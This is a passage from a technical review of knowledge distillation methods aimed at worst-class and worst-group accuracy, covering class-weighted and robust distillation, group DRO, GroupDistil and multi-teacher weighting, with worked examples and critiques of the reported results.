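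Smaller datasets gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, self-distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 0.9 and 3.3 points. The long-tailed versions, CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, reduce the number of training images progressively across classes, so that the most common class has 100 times as many as the rarest. Accuracy on the worst class rose by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10-LT but fell by 1.5 on CIFAR-100-LT. Rarity alone therefore doesn't predict which classes distillation will harm.

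A better predictor may be how confidently the teacher is wrong. The teacher's margin on a test image $x$ of class $y$ is its probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class, $t_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} t_j(x)$. The margin is negative when the teacher prefers a wrong class. The paper sorted the classes of CIFAR-100-LT into ten bins by the teacher's accuracy and found negative average margins in five of them. In those bins, the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher.

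A large teacher classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, and the student learns from those same images, so it isn't obvious how these errors reach the student. *Teacher's pet* argues that a student that matches the teacher's probabilities on training images will also generalise like the teacher, and so make similar mistakes on new images. Repeated distillation fits this explanation. A network trained without a teacher averaged 3.0% accuracy on the ten worst classes of CIFAR-100-LT. A student distilled from that network averaged 0.9%, and a second student distilled from the first averaged 0.0%, while accuracy over all classes stayed at about 45%.

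The paper also includes a test on demographic groups, in which a forest of 500 decision trees was distilled into a single tree to predict who earns at least $50,000 in a dataset of about 48,000 people. In the detailed figures, accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian and Pacific Islander men with low incomes and rose by 19.6 points for those with high incomes. The summary of results lists the 5.9-point loss simply as one for Asian men. Among men of all races, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for low earners and rose by 8.4 for high earners. The distilled tree evidently predicted high incomes for men more often, which is a change in the balance of errors more than a loss for one ethnic group.

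### Trusting the teacher less on some classes

Ordinary distillation puts the same weight $\lambda$ on imitating the teacher for every example. *Teacher's pet* replaces it with a separate weight $\lambda_y$ for each class, so that an example with label $y$ contributes

$$(1-\lambda_y)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, s(x)\big) + \lambda_y\,\mathrm{CE}\big(t(x), s(x)\big)$$

With $L$ classes, the weight is

$$\lambda_y = \max\Big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{x|y}\Big[t_y(x) - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{j\neq y} t_j(x)\Big]\Big)$$

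The expectation is an average over held-out images of class $y$, since the teacher's accuracy on its own training images would be misleadingly high.

This rule can give the teacher weight even on classes where it is wrong on average, although the paper says the rule ignores the teacher completely there. Because the teacher's probabilities sum to one, the formula simplifies to $\lambda_y = \max\big(0, (L\,m_y - 1)/(L-1)\big)$, where $m_y$ is the teacher's mean probability for class $y$ on images of that class. The weight therefore reaches zero only when $m_y$ falls to $1/L$, the probability that a uniform guess would give. For example, if there are 100 classes and the teacher gives 30% to the right answer and 60% to a particular wrong one on images of one class, its margin is −0.3 but $\lambda_y$ is still 0.29. With many classes, the teacher's weight on each class is close to the mean probability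 it gives the right answer.

This worked best on CIFAR-100-LT, again with self-distillation. Average accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.3% without a teacher, 0.9% with ordinary distillation and 4.2% with class-specific weights. Accuracy over all classes was 45.4% with ordinary distillation and 48.6% with the weights. On ImageNet, the weights raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 22.0% to 23.2%, slightly below the 23.6% of a network without a teacher. Falling back on labels helps little when a class has almost no images, and on a long-tailed version of ImageNet, accuracy on the hundred worst classes stayed at 1.1%.

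Shuffling the weights at random among the classes of CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 56.6% to 53.1%. A much cruder rule, which drops the teacher for the hardest tenth of classes and keeps it for the rest, reached 55.8%, with a spread of 1.2 points between runs. The exact formula may therefore matter less than identifying the classes on which the teacher is unreliable.

### Standard, balanced and robust objectives

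Changing $\lambda_y$ alters what the student learns from each class but not how much each class counts. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, change the second. Let $\pi_y$ be the frequency of class $y$ in training and $R_y$ the student's average loss on that class. With $m$ classes, they compare three objectives:

$$L_{\text{std}} = \sum_y \pi_y R_y \qquad L_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_y R_y \qquad L_{\text{rob}} = \max_y R_y$$

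The standard objective weights classes by frequency, the balanced one weights them equally, and the robust one considers only the class with the highest loss. The two students from the emergency example show the difference, with "emergency" as the label and error rates in place of losses. Student A errs on 2% of ordinary calls and 30% of emergencies, so it scores 3.4% on the standard objective, 16% on the balanced one and 30% on the robust one. Student B errs on 6% and 12% and scores 6.3%, 9% and 12%, so only the standard objective favours A.

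For distillation, Wang and colleagues replace the true labels with the teacher's probabilities. An example then belongs partly to every class, so that a call to which the teacher gives a 20% chance of being an emergency counts as a fifth of an emergency. If $\bar t_y$ is the teacher's average probability for class $y$ over the $n$ training examples, the student's estimated loss on that class is

$$\hat R_y = \frac{1}{n\,\bar t_y}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_y(x_i)\,\ell\big(y, s(x_i)\big)$$

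These weights act on each class within an example, not on the example as a whole, which avoids the trap described earlier for label shift. If the classes have weights $q_y$, the student's best prediction for an input is proportional to $q_y\,t_y(x)/\bar t_y$. In the emergency example, the teacher's 20% was correct for the old mixture, in which emergencies were 5% of calls. With $q = 0.6$ for emergencies and 0.4 for ordinary calls, the student's target becomes

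$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.20/0.05}{0.6 \times 0.20/0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.80/0.95} \approx 0.88$$

This matches the earlier figure from Bayes' rule.

### Updating the class weights

The robust objective doesn't require the deployment frequencies, but its maximum is awkward to optimise directly, since a small batch of images gives a poor estimate of which class is worst. Wang and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_y$ for each class, with the weights summing to one, and alternate between adjusting the weights and training the student. One round has four steps:

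1. Measure the student's loss $\hat R_y$ on each class, using a validation set.
2. Multiply each $q_y$ by $\exp(\gamma \hat R_y)$, where $\gamma$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Train the student for a few steps with the new weights.

This is an exponentiated gradient update. In the experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.1 and the weight update used error rates as the loss. Suppose three classes start with equal weights and have error rates of 10%, 20% and 60%. After one round, the weights are 32.7%, 33.0% and 34.3%. If the error rates stayed the same for 50 rounds, the weights would be 7%, 11% and 82%. In practice, the third class should improve as its weight grows, which slows the growth.

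For the training step, Wang and colleagues don't simply multiply the loss by the weights, because a large network that already fits every training example has almost no loss left to multiply. They build the weights into the loss as margins. Writing $c_y = q_y/\bar t_y$ for the cost of class $y$ and $z_y$ for the student's logit, and leaving out a constant factor, the loss on one example is

$$\sum_y t_y(x)\,\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq y}\exp\big(\log(c_y/c_j) - (z_y - z_j)\big)\Big)$$

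If class $y$ has ten times the cost of class $j$, its logit must be an extra $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ higher for that part of the loss to be equally small. A network can therefore keep learning about a rare class even after it classifies all of its training images correctly.

### What makes a good teacher for a robust student

A natural guess is that a student with good worst-class accuracy needs a teacher with good worst-class accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that points elsewhere. Let $p_y(x)$ be the true probability of class $y$ and $B$ an upper limit on the loss. Then the difference between the robust objective that the student minimises, computed from the teacher's probabilities, and the true one is at most

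$$B\,\max_y\ \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{t_y(x)}{\mathbb{E}[t_y]} - \frac{p_y(x)}{\pi_y}\right| + \text{estimation error}$$

The estimation error comes from the finite training set. The first term is small if, within each class, the teacher's probabilities are proportional to the true ones across inputs. Wang and colleagues call such a teacher well calibrated within each class.

The emergency example shows why this differs from worst-class accuracy. A teacher with exactly correct probabilities makes the first term zero. But it labels any call with a 20% chance of being an emergency as a non-emergency, so it misses every emergency among those calls and may have low accuracy on the emergency class. The student can still use the 20%, because the class weights raise it to 88%.

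Calibration within each class is also a stricter condition than low expected calibration error. A teacher that assigned every call a 5% probability of being an emergency would have zero expected calibration error on the training mixture, but its outputs would not help the student distinguish emergencies from other calls.

The experiments agree with the bound only indirectly, because the true probabilities for photographs are unknown. On the balanced CIFAR-10, a teacher trained with the robust objective reached 90.1% accuracy on its worst class, and a standard teacher reached 86.5%. But when each teacher was used to train a robust student and to label the validation set, the standard teacher's student reached 90.9% and the robust teacher's student reached 85.1%. On CIFAR-100, the two students reached 43.0% and 27.6% respectively. Making both teacher and student robust can therefore give worse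 results than making only one of them robust.

### Results on long-tailed images

The table gives worst-class accuracy on the two long-tailed datasets, followed by balanced accuracy, the plain average of the class accuracies. The "best robust student" is the one with the highest worst-class accuracy among those trained with the robust objective, whatever the teacher's objective. The first six rows use ResNet-56 for both teacher and student. The last two show compression from a ResNet-56 teacher to a smaller ResNet-32 student.

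| Training | CIFAR-10-LT, worst | CIFAR-10-LT, balanced | CIFAR-100-LT, worst | CIFAR-100-LT, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no distillation | 57.3 | 76.3 | 0.0 | 43.3 |
| Robust, no distillation | 74.8 | 80.3 | 10.3 | 44.3 |
| Standard distillation, one teacher | 36.7 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 43.9 |
| Standard distillation, ten teachers | 60.1 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 45.8 |
| Best robust student, one teacher | 75.6 | 80.8 | 13.2 | 31.9 |
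| Best robust student, ten teachers | 75.1 | 79.3 | 12.9 | 31.6 |
| Compression, standard distillation | 57.2 | 75.8 | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| Compression, best robust student | 74.5 | 78.0 | 13.4 | 33.4 |

On CIFAR-10-LT, worst-class accuracy was 36.7% with standard distillation and 75.6% with robust distillation. Much of this difference is due to an unusually poor baseline. The 36.7% is the average of ten students of a single teacher. When Wang and colleagues gave each student its own retrained teacher, standard distillation reached 60.1%.

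The robust network without distillation is a more demanding baseline, and it reached 74.8%. With one teacher, the best robust student reached 75.6%, which is 0.8 points higher. With ten teachers, the gain was 0.3 points, less than the combined standard error of about 0.5. The 75.6% came from a balanced teacher with a robust student, and that combination fell to 73.1% when the teachers varied. For self-distillation on this dataset, then, nearly all of the benefit comes from the robust objective rather than the teacher.

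An even simpler method did almost as well. Wang and colleagues took a standard teacher and multiplied its output probabilities by one factor per class, chosen on the validation set. This gave 74.3% on the worst class without training a student. It is a natural comparison because, under their theory's assumptions, a self-distilled robust student reproduces the teacher's probabilities scaled in the same way. But the method can't replace distillation when the goal is a smaller network, and it reached only 6.3% on CIFAR-100-LT.

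Distillation added more on CIFAR-100-LT, where the best robust student with ten teachers had a worst-class accuracy 2.6 points higher than the robust network without distillation. But its balanced accuracy was 12.7 points lower. Each class has only about 50 test images, so 2.6 points is little more than one image of the worst class.

The compression results are more useful to someone who needs a small model. On CIFAR-10-LT, the best ResNet-32 student had nearly the same worst-class accuracy as the larger robust network, 74.5% against 74.8%. A ResNet-32 trained with a robust teacher and the standard student objective reached 72.4% on the worst class and 80.7% in balanced accuracy, a combination many users would prefer. The comparison can't separate the teacher's contribution from the objective's, because it doesn't include a ResNet-32 trained with the robust objective on labels alone.

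All the robust methods also used a validation set of a size that would rarely be available in a long-tailed problem. It was half of the original test set, with about 500 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 50 for CIFAR-100, ten times as many as the rarest class has in training. This doesn't bias the comparison between robust training with and without a teacher, since both used the set. But an engineer with 500 labelled images of a rare class would probably want to train on most of them. Letting the teacher label the validation set for the weight updates reduces the need for labels, though the researchers still used true labels to choose the temperature.

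On the full ImageNet, the robust objective did not bring self-distilled students up to the undistilled baseline on the worst classes. A standard ResNet-34 trained without distillation averaged 28.1% accuracy on its 50 worst classes, while the best self-distilled student averaged 26.6%. In compression to a ResNet-18, using a robust teacher with a standard student raised worst-50 accuracy from 20.6% to 23.9% but lowered overall accuracy from 65.0% to 60.2%.

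### From classes to groups

Group DRO applies the same idea to groups such as "waterbirds on land". In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, each group $g$ has a weight $q_g$. After drawing an example from group $g$, the algorithm multiplies $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network with the example's gradient multiplied by the new $q_g$. Training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

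A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance, for example by drawing equally from every group. Sagawa and colleagues compared fixed weights with group DRO on networks trained without distillation. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0% with fixed weights and 91.4% with group DRO, and on CelebA it was 83.3% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words often accompany contradictions, fixed weights gave 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of standard training, and group DRO gave 77.7%. Equal weights overemphasised the smallest group in MultiNLI at the expense of others.

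If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. For neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which a compromise solution has a loss of 0.6 on the worse point. Every choice of fixed weights favours a solution that fits one point well but has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

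Weighting by group can help even when the groups are inexact. For CelebA, where the misleading feature is gender, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training.

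### GroupDistil on bird photographs

In *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, Vilouras, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace the usual cross-entropy loss in group distributionally robust optimisation with a distillation loss. Their method, GroupDistil, minimises $\sum_g q_g \mathcal{L}_g$, where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the distillation loss on group $g$, weighted 90% towards imitating the teacher and 10% towards matching the labels. The group weights $q_g$ rise where the student's loss is high. These are usually the groups on which the student disagrees with the teacher, so the method depends on the teacher being right about them.

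For Waterbirds, Vilouras and colleagues used a ResNet-50 teacher trained with group DRO and a ResNet-18 student. They report averages over three runs.

| Model | Adjusted average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 teacher, group DRO | 90.9 | 86.8 |
| ResNet-18, group DRO without a teacher | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| ResNet-18, plain distillation | 95.2 ± 0.1 | 78.0 ± 1.5 |
| ResNet-18, GroupDistil | 86.6 ± 0.8 | 81.7 ± 0.8 |

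Compared with plain distillation, GroupDistil raised worst-group accuracy by 3.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 8.6 points. Its worst-group accuracy was also 2.1 points higher than that of group DRO without a teacher. Pre-training may explain part of this 2.1-point difference, because the distilled students began with weights pre-trained on ImageNet, while the paper describes the network without a teacher as "trained from scratch".

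### When the trade is worth making

Whether a gain of 3.7 points justifies a loss of 8.6 depends on how common the worst group is in deployment. Let $G$ be the gain on the worst group, $D$ the loss in average accuracy, and $s$ the worst group's share of the mixture behind that average. The advantage of GroupDistil over plain distillation is $-D$ when the worst group has share $s$ and $+G$ when it makes up all of the inputs. If the other groups keep their relative proportions, the advantage changes linearly between these points and is zero at a share of

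$$\pi^* = \frac{D + sG}{D + G}$$

The value of $s$ depends on what "adjusted average" means. The Waterbirds test set is more evenly mixed than the training set, so Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy on each group and weight it by the group's share of the training data. Vilouras and colleagues don't define the term, but presumably follow them. If the worst group is the smallest one, waterbirds on land, $s$ is 56/4,795, or 1.2%. Accuracy on the other three groups together then falls from 95.4% to 86.7%, and

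$$\pi^* = \frac{8.6 + 0.012 \times 3.7}{8.6 + 3.7} \approx 0.70$$

GroupDistil would therefore make fewer errors overall only if waterbirds on land made up more than about 70% of deployment inputs, roughly 60 times their share in training. This threshold depends little on how the average is defined. With $s$ at 11%, roughly the group's share of the test set, the threshold is 73%.

The size of the gain matters more. Its uncertainty is about 1.7 points, found by combining the spreads of the two worst-group figures. A gain of 5.4 points would lower the break-even share to 62%, and a gain of 2.0 would raise it to 81%. The calculation also assumes that both students do worst on the same group, but Vilouras and colleagues report only each student's lowest group accuracy. If GroupDistil did worst on another group, its accuracy on waterbirds on land would be higher than 81.7%. If it were 90%, for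 example, the break-even share would be 42%.

Counting all errors equally may also be wrong. With waterbirds on land making up a quarter of the inputs, GroupDistil would be the better choice if an error on them were more than about seven times as serious as any other error. Someone who knew nothing about the deployment mixture might still prefer a guaranteed 81.7% to a guaranteed 78.0%.

Reweighting does not always sacrifice this much average accuracy for its worst-group gain. For Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 on the same dataset, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% but raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4%. The same formula gives a break-even share of 12%. GroupDistil probably had less to gain over plain distillation because the teacher was already robust and plain distillation passed some of that robustness to the student without group weights.

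### Heart scans from rare scanners

Vilouras and colleagues also tested GroupDistil on heart MRI scans. The models had to distinguish patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, from healthy people. The groups were makes of scanner. In each of two experiments, the training data included only two patients per class from one make, and the test used other patients scanned on that make. The teacher was a ResNet-18 and the student was a DenseNet-121. The percentages are averages over five runs.

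| Scanner in the test | Test patients | Teacher | Student, group DRO only | Plain distillation | GroupDistil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 6 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 55.8 ± 7.0 | 62.8 ± 4.9 |
| Canon | 16 | 62.2 | 56.2 | 64.2 ± 7.4 | 66.5 ± 2.8 |

GroupDistil had the highest average both times, but this is very weak evidence. The researchers took 20 frames from each patient, and frames of the same heart are far from independent, so the number of patients matters more than the number of images. With six patients, misclassifying all of one person's frames changes accuracy by 16.7 points, more than twice the gain of 7.0. With sixteen, the same error changes it by 6.3 points, and the gain was 2.3. The spreads in the table show only how accuracy varied between training runs on the same patients, not how it would change with other patients. The teacher was also barely better than chance (50%) on the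 GE scans.

### Weighting single examples without group labels

GroupDistil requires a group label for every training example, which Vilouras and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive in practice. One way to avoid needing these labels is to weight each example by its estimated effect on the model's validation performance. *Knowledge Distillation with Adapted Weight* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

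Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the student's loss on training example $i$, $\bar g_{\text{val}}$ the average gradient on the validation set, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The influence score and the weight are

$$\phi_i = -\,\bar g_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\tilde\phi_i}}$$

where $\tilde\phi_i$ is a normalised version of $\phi_i$. A negative score means that giving the example more weight should lower the validation loss. An example with a score of zero keeps a weight of 1, while scores of −1 and +1 give weights of 1.46 and 0.54. The method then trains the student with these weights, recomputes them and repeats. In its full form it also uses them to update the teacher.

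Wu and colleagues prove that weights of this kind lower the validation loss, provided that a first-order approximation holds and the effects of different examples add up. Those conditions are plausible for small changes to a few examples, but less so when every weight can move between 0 and 2. The method also has to rely on approximations, because $H$ has about $10^{14}$ entries for a student with 11 million parameters. Wu and colleagues note that the method is rarely practical for large models.

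Information about deployment has to come from the validation set. If that set resembles deployment, the scores can favour rare but important examples without anyone naming the groups. However, no weight can exceed 2, and the emergency example needed a weight of 12. If the validation set has the same proportions as the training data, the method could instead reduce the weight of rare examples. It might treat a photograph of a waterbird on land as harmful, for example, because the photograph conflicts with a rule that works for most of the validation images.

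The experiments don't settle this, because the inputs, class frequencies and groups don't shift between training and test. They show that the weights can detect bad labels. When Wu and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the training labels in CIFAR-100, a student trained with influence weights reached 69.6% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for one trained with ordinary distillation. With 20% of the labels changed, the figures were 59.3% and 57.9%. Most of the mislabelled examples received weights below 1. Group DRO would tend to give more weight to a group full of wrong labels, because its loss would be high.

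On clean data, weighting the student's examples raised its accuracy only modestly. With a fixed teacher, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 56.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.9% to 75.3% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When the weights were also used to update the teacher, the student reached 60.7% on CIFAR-10 and 75.6% on SVHN. The paper's larger gains on CIFAR-100 also come from this joint training, in which some teachers improved by more than ten points, so they are little evidence for the value of weighting the student's examples alone.

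## How can several teachers be weighted by input or context?

When a student learns from several teachers, the designer must decide how much it should rely on each one for each input. Different teachers may be reliable in different conditions, so well-chosen weights could help under distribution shift. But most signs of a teacher's reliability come from the training data, so weights based on them can favour the wrong teacher when conditions change.

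### What a weighted mixture can achieve

If teacher $k$ has weight $a_k$ on an input and the weights sum to one, the distillation part of the loss is

$$\sum_k a_k\,\mathrm{KL}(t_k\,\|\,s) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(\sum_k a_k t_k\,\Big\|\,s\Big) + \text{a term that does not depend on } s$$

Training the student on the weighted sum of the losses therefore has the same effect as training it on a single target, the weighted average of the teachers' probabilities. For each class, this average lies between the teachers' lowest and highest probabilities, so no choice of weights can move the target outside that range.

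Suppose the student trains on a photograph of a waterbird on land, and that photograph was not in its teachers' training data. Teacher A, which is debiased, gives "waterbird" a probability of 70%. Teachers B and C rely mainly on the background and give it 5% and 10%. Plain averaging sets the target at 28%. Putting all the weight on A would raise it to 70%, but with only B and C, no choice of weights could raise it above 10%.

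The weights apply only during training. The deployed student is a single network that runs without its teachers, so it can't switch to a different teacher when the context changes.

### Confidence and entropy

The simplest rules trust the teacher that is most sure of its answer. If $c_k$ is teacher $k$'s highest class probability, Chaban, Manziuk and Radiuk (2025), in *Method of adaptive knowledge distillation from multi-teacher to student deep learning models*, set

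$$a_k = \frac{\exp(c_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/\tau)}$$

where a low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the most confident teacher. Other methods use the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, $-\sum_i t_i \log t_i$, which is low when one class dominates. Neither quantity depends on the true label, so these rules also work on unlabelled inputs.

On the waterbird photograph, the teachers' confidences are 70%, 95% and 90%. With $\tau = 0.1$, their weights are 5%, 59% and 36%, and the target falls from 28% to 10%. The rule favours B and C because they are confident, and they are confident because their shortcut worked in training. Zhang, Chen and Wang (2022) make the same objection to entropy weights in *Confidence-Aware Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, saying that these weights favour models with "blind faith" in their predictions.

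Confidence is a better basis for weighting teachers when it drops on unfamiliar inputs. *MMT-ARD* (2025) distils vision-language models from one ordinary teacher and one trained to resist adversarial attacks. It reports that, on attacked images, the resistant teacher tends to have high confidence where its defence succeeds and low confidence where it fails. An engineer would need to check that this also holds for the shift expected in deployment before relying on it.

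Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors*, use entropy weights in a different kind of mixture. They represent each teacher by a probability distribution over possible student predictions, with its peak at the teacher's own prediction, and add these distributions together. If $f_k(s)$ is the density that teacher $k$'s distribution assigns to the student's current prediction, differentiating the logarithm of the sum shows that the teacher's effective weight is

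$$r_k = \frac{a_k f_k(s)}{\sum_j a_j f_j(s)}$$

The method therefore pulls the student most strongly towards the teachers it already resembles. Suppose one teacher gives "waterbird" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Their entropies are equal, so $a_k$ is 0.5 for both, and an ordinary mixture would have a target of 50%. With the method's strength parameter at 10, a student currently at 60% would put an effective weight of 96% on the first teacher, while a student at 40% would put 96% on the second. This avoids a meaningless compromise between teachers, but a student that has begun to use a shortcut will lean towards the teachers that share it, and only the true labels counteract this.

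### A test of confidence weights on heart scans

Chaban and colleagues call their full method enhanced multi-teacher knowledge distillation (EMTKD). It has three stages:

1. Train each teacher on the source data while penalising features that reveal which dataset an image comes from.
2. For each image from the target data, multiply each teacher's internal features by its confidence weight, and let a small attention network combine them.
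3. Train the student to match the combined features, to fit the labels on the 20% of target images that have them, and to fit its own confident predictions on the rest.

The source was a set of heart MRI scans from 100 patients, and the target was another collection from several makes of scanner. The full method had a reported accuracy of 88.5% on the target. Accuracy was 84.0% when the method averaged the teachers equally, 81.2% without the penalty on dataset-specific features, and 85.5% without the student's own predictions as labels. Plain averaging without any of these components reached 74.2%.

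On these figures, confidence weights add 4.5 points, but there are good reasons to doubt this gain. The version without confidence weights has exactly the same accuracy, precision, recall, F1 score and table of correct and incorrect classifications as a rival method in the same paper. That table is based on an "assumed" 500 test cases per class. The paper does not report how much results varied between runs. It also reports that accuracy rose from 73.5% with one teacher to 88.5% with three, a surprisingly large gain from teachers that share an architecture and a source dataset.

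EMTKD also needs images from the target hospital or scanner, labels for a fifth of them, and a separate target validation set for tuning. *Multi-Dataset Cross-Domain Knowledge Distillation for Unified Medical Image Segmentation, Classification, and Detection* (2026) has a similar requirement, because its method trains every source teacher on the target dataset as well. Such methods can adapt a student to a known target domain, but they offer no particular protection against an unanticipated shift.

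### Accuracy and true labels

An engineer without target data can weight each teacher in proportion to its accuracy on held-out training data. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026), a paper on combining models without distilling them, uses this rule as a baseline. The weights stay nearly equal when the teachers have similar accuracies. If A, B and C were right on 93%, 97% and 96% of validation images, their weights would be 32.5%, 33.9% and 33.6%, and the target for the waterbird would stay at 28%.

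The small differences can also favour the wrong teacher. With the coloured digits, validation accuracy could favour a teacher that classified by colour, just as it could favour such a student. Qiao, Chen and Peng raise this problem for ensembles in general in *Structure-informed Risk Minimization for Robust Ensemble Learning*, since the validation data may not represent the test conditions. Another baseline in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* applies group DRO to the models' weights.

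A single accuracy figure per teacher also hides differences between inputs. Zhang, Chen and Wang therefore weight each teacher by its loss on the true label of each training example. Their formula simplifies, because the exponential of the cross-entropy is one divided by $p_k$, the probability teacher $k$ gives the true label:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{1/p_k}{\sum_j 1/p_j}\right)$$

On the waterbird photograph, the weights become 48%, 18% and 34%, and the target rises to 38%, compared with 28% from plain averaging. The rule can almost exclude one bad teacher, but it cannot concentrate the weight on one good teacher because no weight can exceed $1/(K-1)$. With ten teachers, one giving the right answer 70% and nine giving it 7.5%, the good teacher gets a weight of 11.0% and the others get 9.9% each. The target is 14.4%, barely higher than the 13.8% from plain averaging.

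Held-out images are a better basis for the weights than the teacher's training images, as with the class-specific weights in *Teacher's pet*. But held-out images provide no information about contexts missing from the labelled data.

In tests on CIFAR-100 without distribution shift, Zhang, Chen and Wang's method gave students higher accuracy than plain averaging did, by a mean of 1.1 percentage points over seven pairings of teacher and student architectures. The mean gain from entropy weights was 0.3 points. The method also makes the student match the teachers' intermediate features, which may account for much of its gain. In the one pairing where they removed feature matching, accuracy was 68.1%, below the 68.9% from plain averaging.

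### Agreement between gradients

The gradient of each teacher's distillation loss shows how the student would have to change to imitate that teacher. In *Agree to Disagree*, Du, You and colleagues (2020) use these gradients in a method called AE-KD. They treat each teacher's loss as a separate objective and look for a change to the student that reduces all of them, with a parameter that sets how much disagreement to tolerate.

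A standard solution to such problems chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Following this gradient reduces every teacher's loss if the teachers' gradients broadly agree, but it can be zero if they conflict. For one input, the combined gradient with respect to the student's logits is proportional to $s - \sum_k a_k t_k$. A student that currently gives the waterbird 30% lies between A's 70% and the others' 5% and 10%, so some choice of weights sets the target at exactly 30%, and the student then learns nothing from its teachers about that photograph.

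A limit on each teacher's weight prevents this stalemate, but a limit close to $1/K$ brings the method back to plain averaging. Zhang, Chen and Wang object that AE-KD favours the majority opinion. Under correlation shift the majority may well be wrong, because teachers trained on the same data tend to learn the same shortcut. Their agreement is then evidence of shared training and may not reflect the conditions of use.

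In Zhang, Chen and Wang's comparison, AE-KD was on average 0.1 points less accurate than plain averaging. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation with Reinforcement Learning for Visual Recognition*, found AE-KD 0.1 to 0.3 points more accurate with convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. AE-KD is therefore a weak baseline even without a distribution shift, and beating it is little evidence that a new method works well.

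### Learned policies

Yang, Yu and colleagues let a small network choose the weights. For each image and teacher, this network receives the teacher's features, its logits, its loss on the true label and two measures of how far the student is from it. It outputs weights, the student trains with them for a batch, and the network then adjusts its choices to increase a reward:

$$R_k = -\mathrm{CE}(y, s) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_k - \beta\,D_k$$

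$\mathrm{KL}_k$ is the divergence between the student's probabilities and those of teacher $k$, and $D_k$ is the distance between their features. In the full method, the learned weights make up a third of the final weights. The rest comes from the label-based rule of Zhang, Chen and Wang and from a fixed rule that uses the distance between student and teacher.

On CIFAR-100, this method scored a mean of 0.3 points higher than the label-based rule across four student networks, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On ImageNet, it scored a mean of 1.2 points higher than plain averaging across two convolutional students. The evaluation did not include shifted test data.

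The reward gives some cause for concern because its first term, the student's loss on the true label, is the same for every teacher. On any one image, the teacher with the highest reward is therefore the one the student already matches most closely. If the student has begun to recognise birds by the background, teachers B and C will receive higher rewards than A. The policy can still identify a bad teacher from that teacher's loss on the label, which is one of the policy's inputs, but only where that loss is high on training images. The policy does not require information about deployment and cannot use any.

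### Matching teachers to recorded domains

Instead of inferring reliability, the designer can record the context of each training example and specify which teacher suits it. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USAD 2.0*, do this for an audio encoder, a network that turns sound into features for other models to use. The three teachers specialise in speech, general sounds and music. For a clip from a known domain, the weights are

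$$a_{\text{match}} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + M - 1} \qquad a_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{\alpha + M - 1}$$

where $M$ is the number of teachers. Chang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, which gives the matching teacher 83% of the weight and the other two 8% each. If the domain is unknown, all three have equal weights.

They measured a 25-million-parameter student's error rate in recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and its accuracy in classifying everyday sounds and musical pitches.

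| Teachers and weights | Phoneme error rate | Sound accuracy | Pitch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and general sound, equal weights | 8.8 | 80.3 | 55.1 |
| All three, equal weights | 13.3 | 83.4 | 69.1 |
| All three, weights by domain | 8.7 | 85.7 | 70.3 |

With equal weights, the three-teacher student was much better at music than the two-teacher student but made about 50% more phoneme errors. Domain weights removed the increase in phoneme errors and kept the gain in music. Values of $\alpha$ well above 10 reduced performance. Chang and colleagues suggest that a student can learn something useful from a mismatched teacher, since speech often occurs in mixed audio.

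This is good evidence that a recorded context can prevent specialists from interfering with one another, but it does not test robustness to new contexts, because training covered all three domains. The labels are also coarse. They follow the purpose of each clip's source dataset, so a conversation with background music may count as speech. Speech makes up 77% of the training hours and music only 9%, and teacher weights do not change this imbalance.

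The designer has to know which contexts will occur and which teacher is best in each. For language models, *Distill What You Trust* (2026) replaces domain labels with reliability estimates that can change from one token to the next. Flouro and Chadwick set out general formal conditions for context weights.

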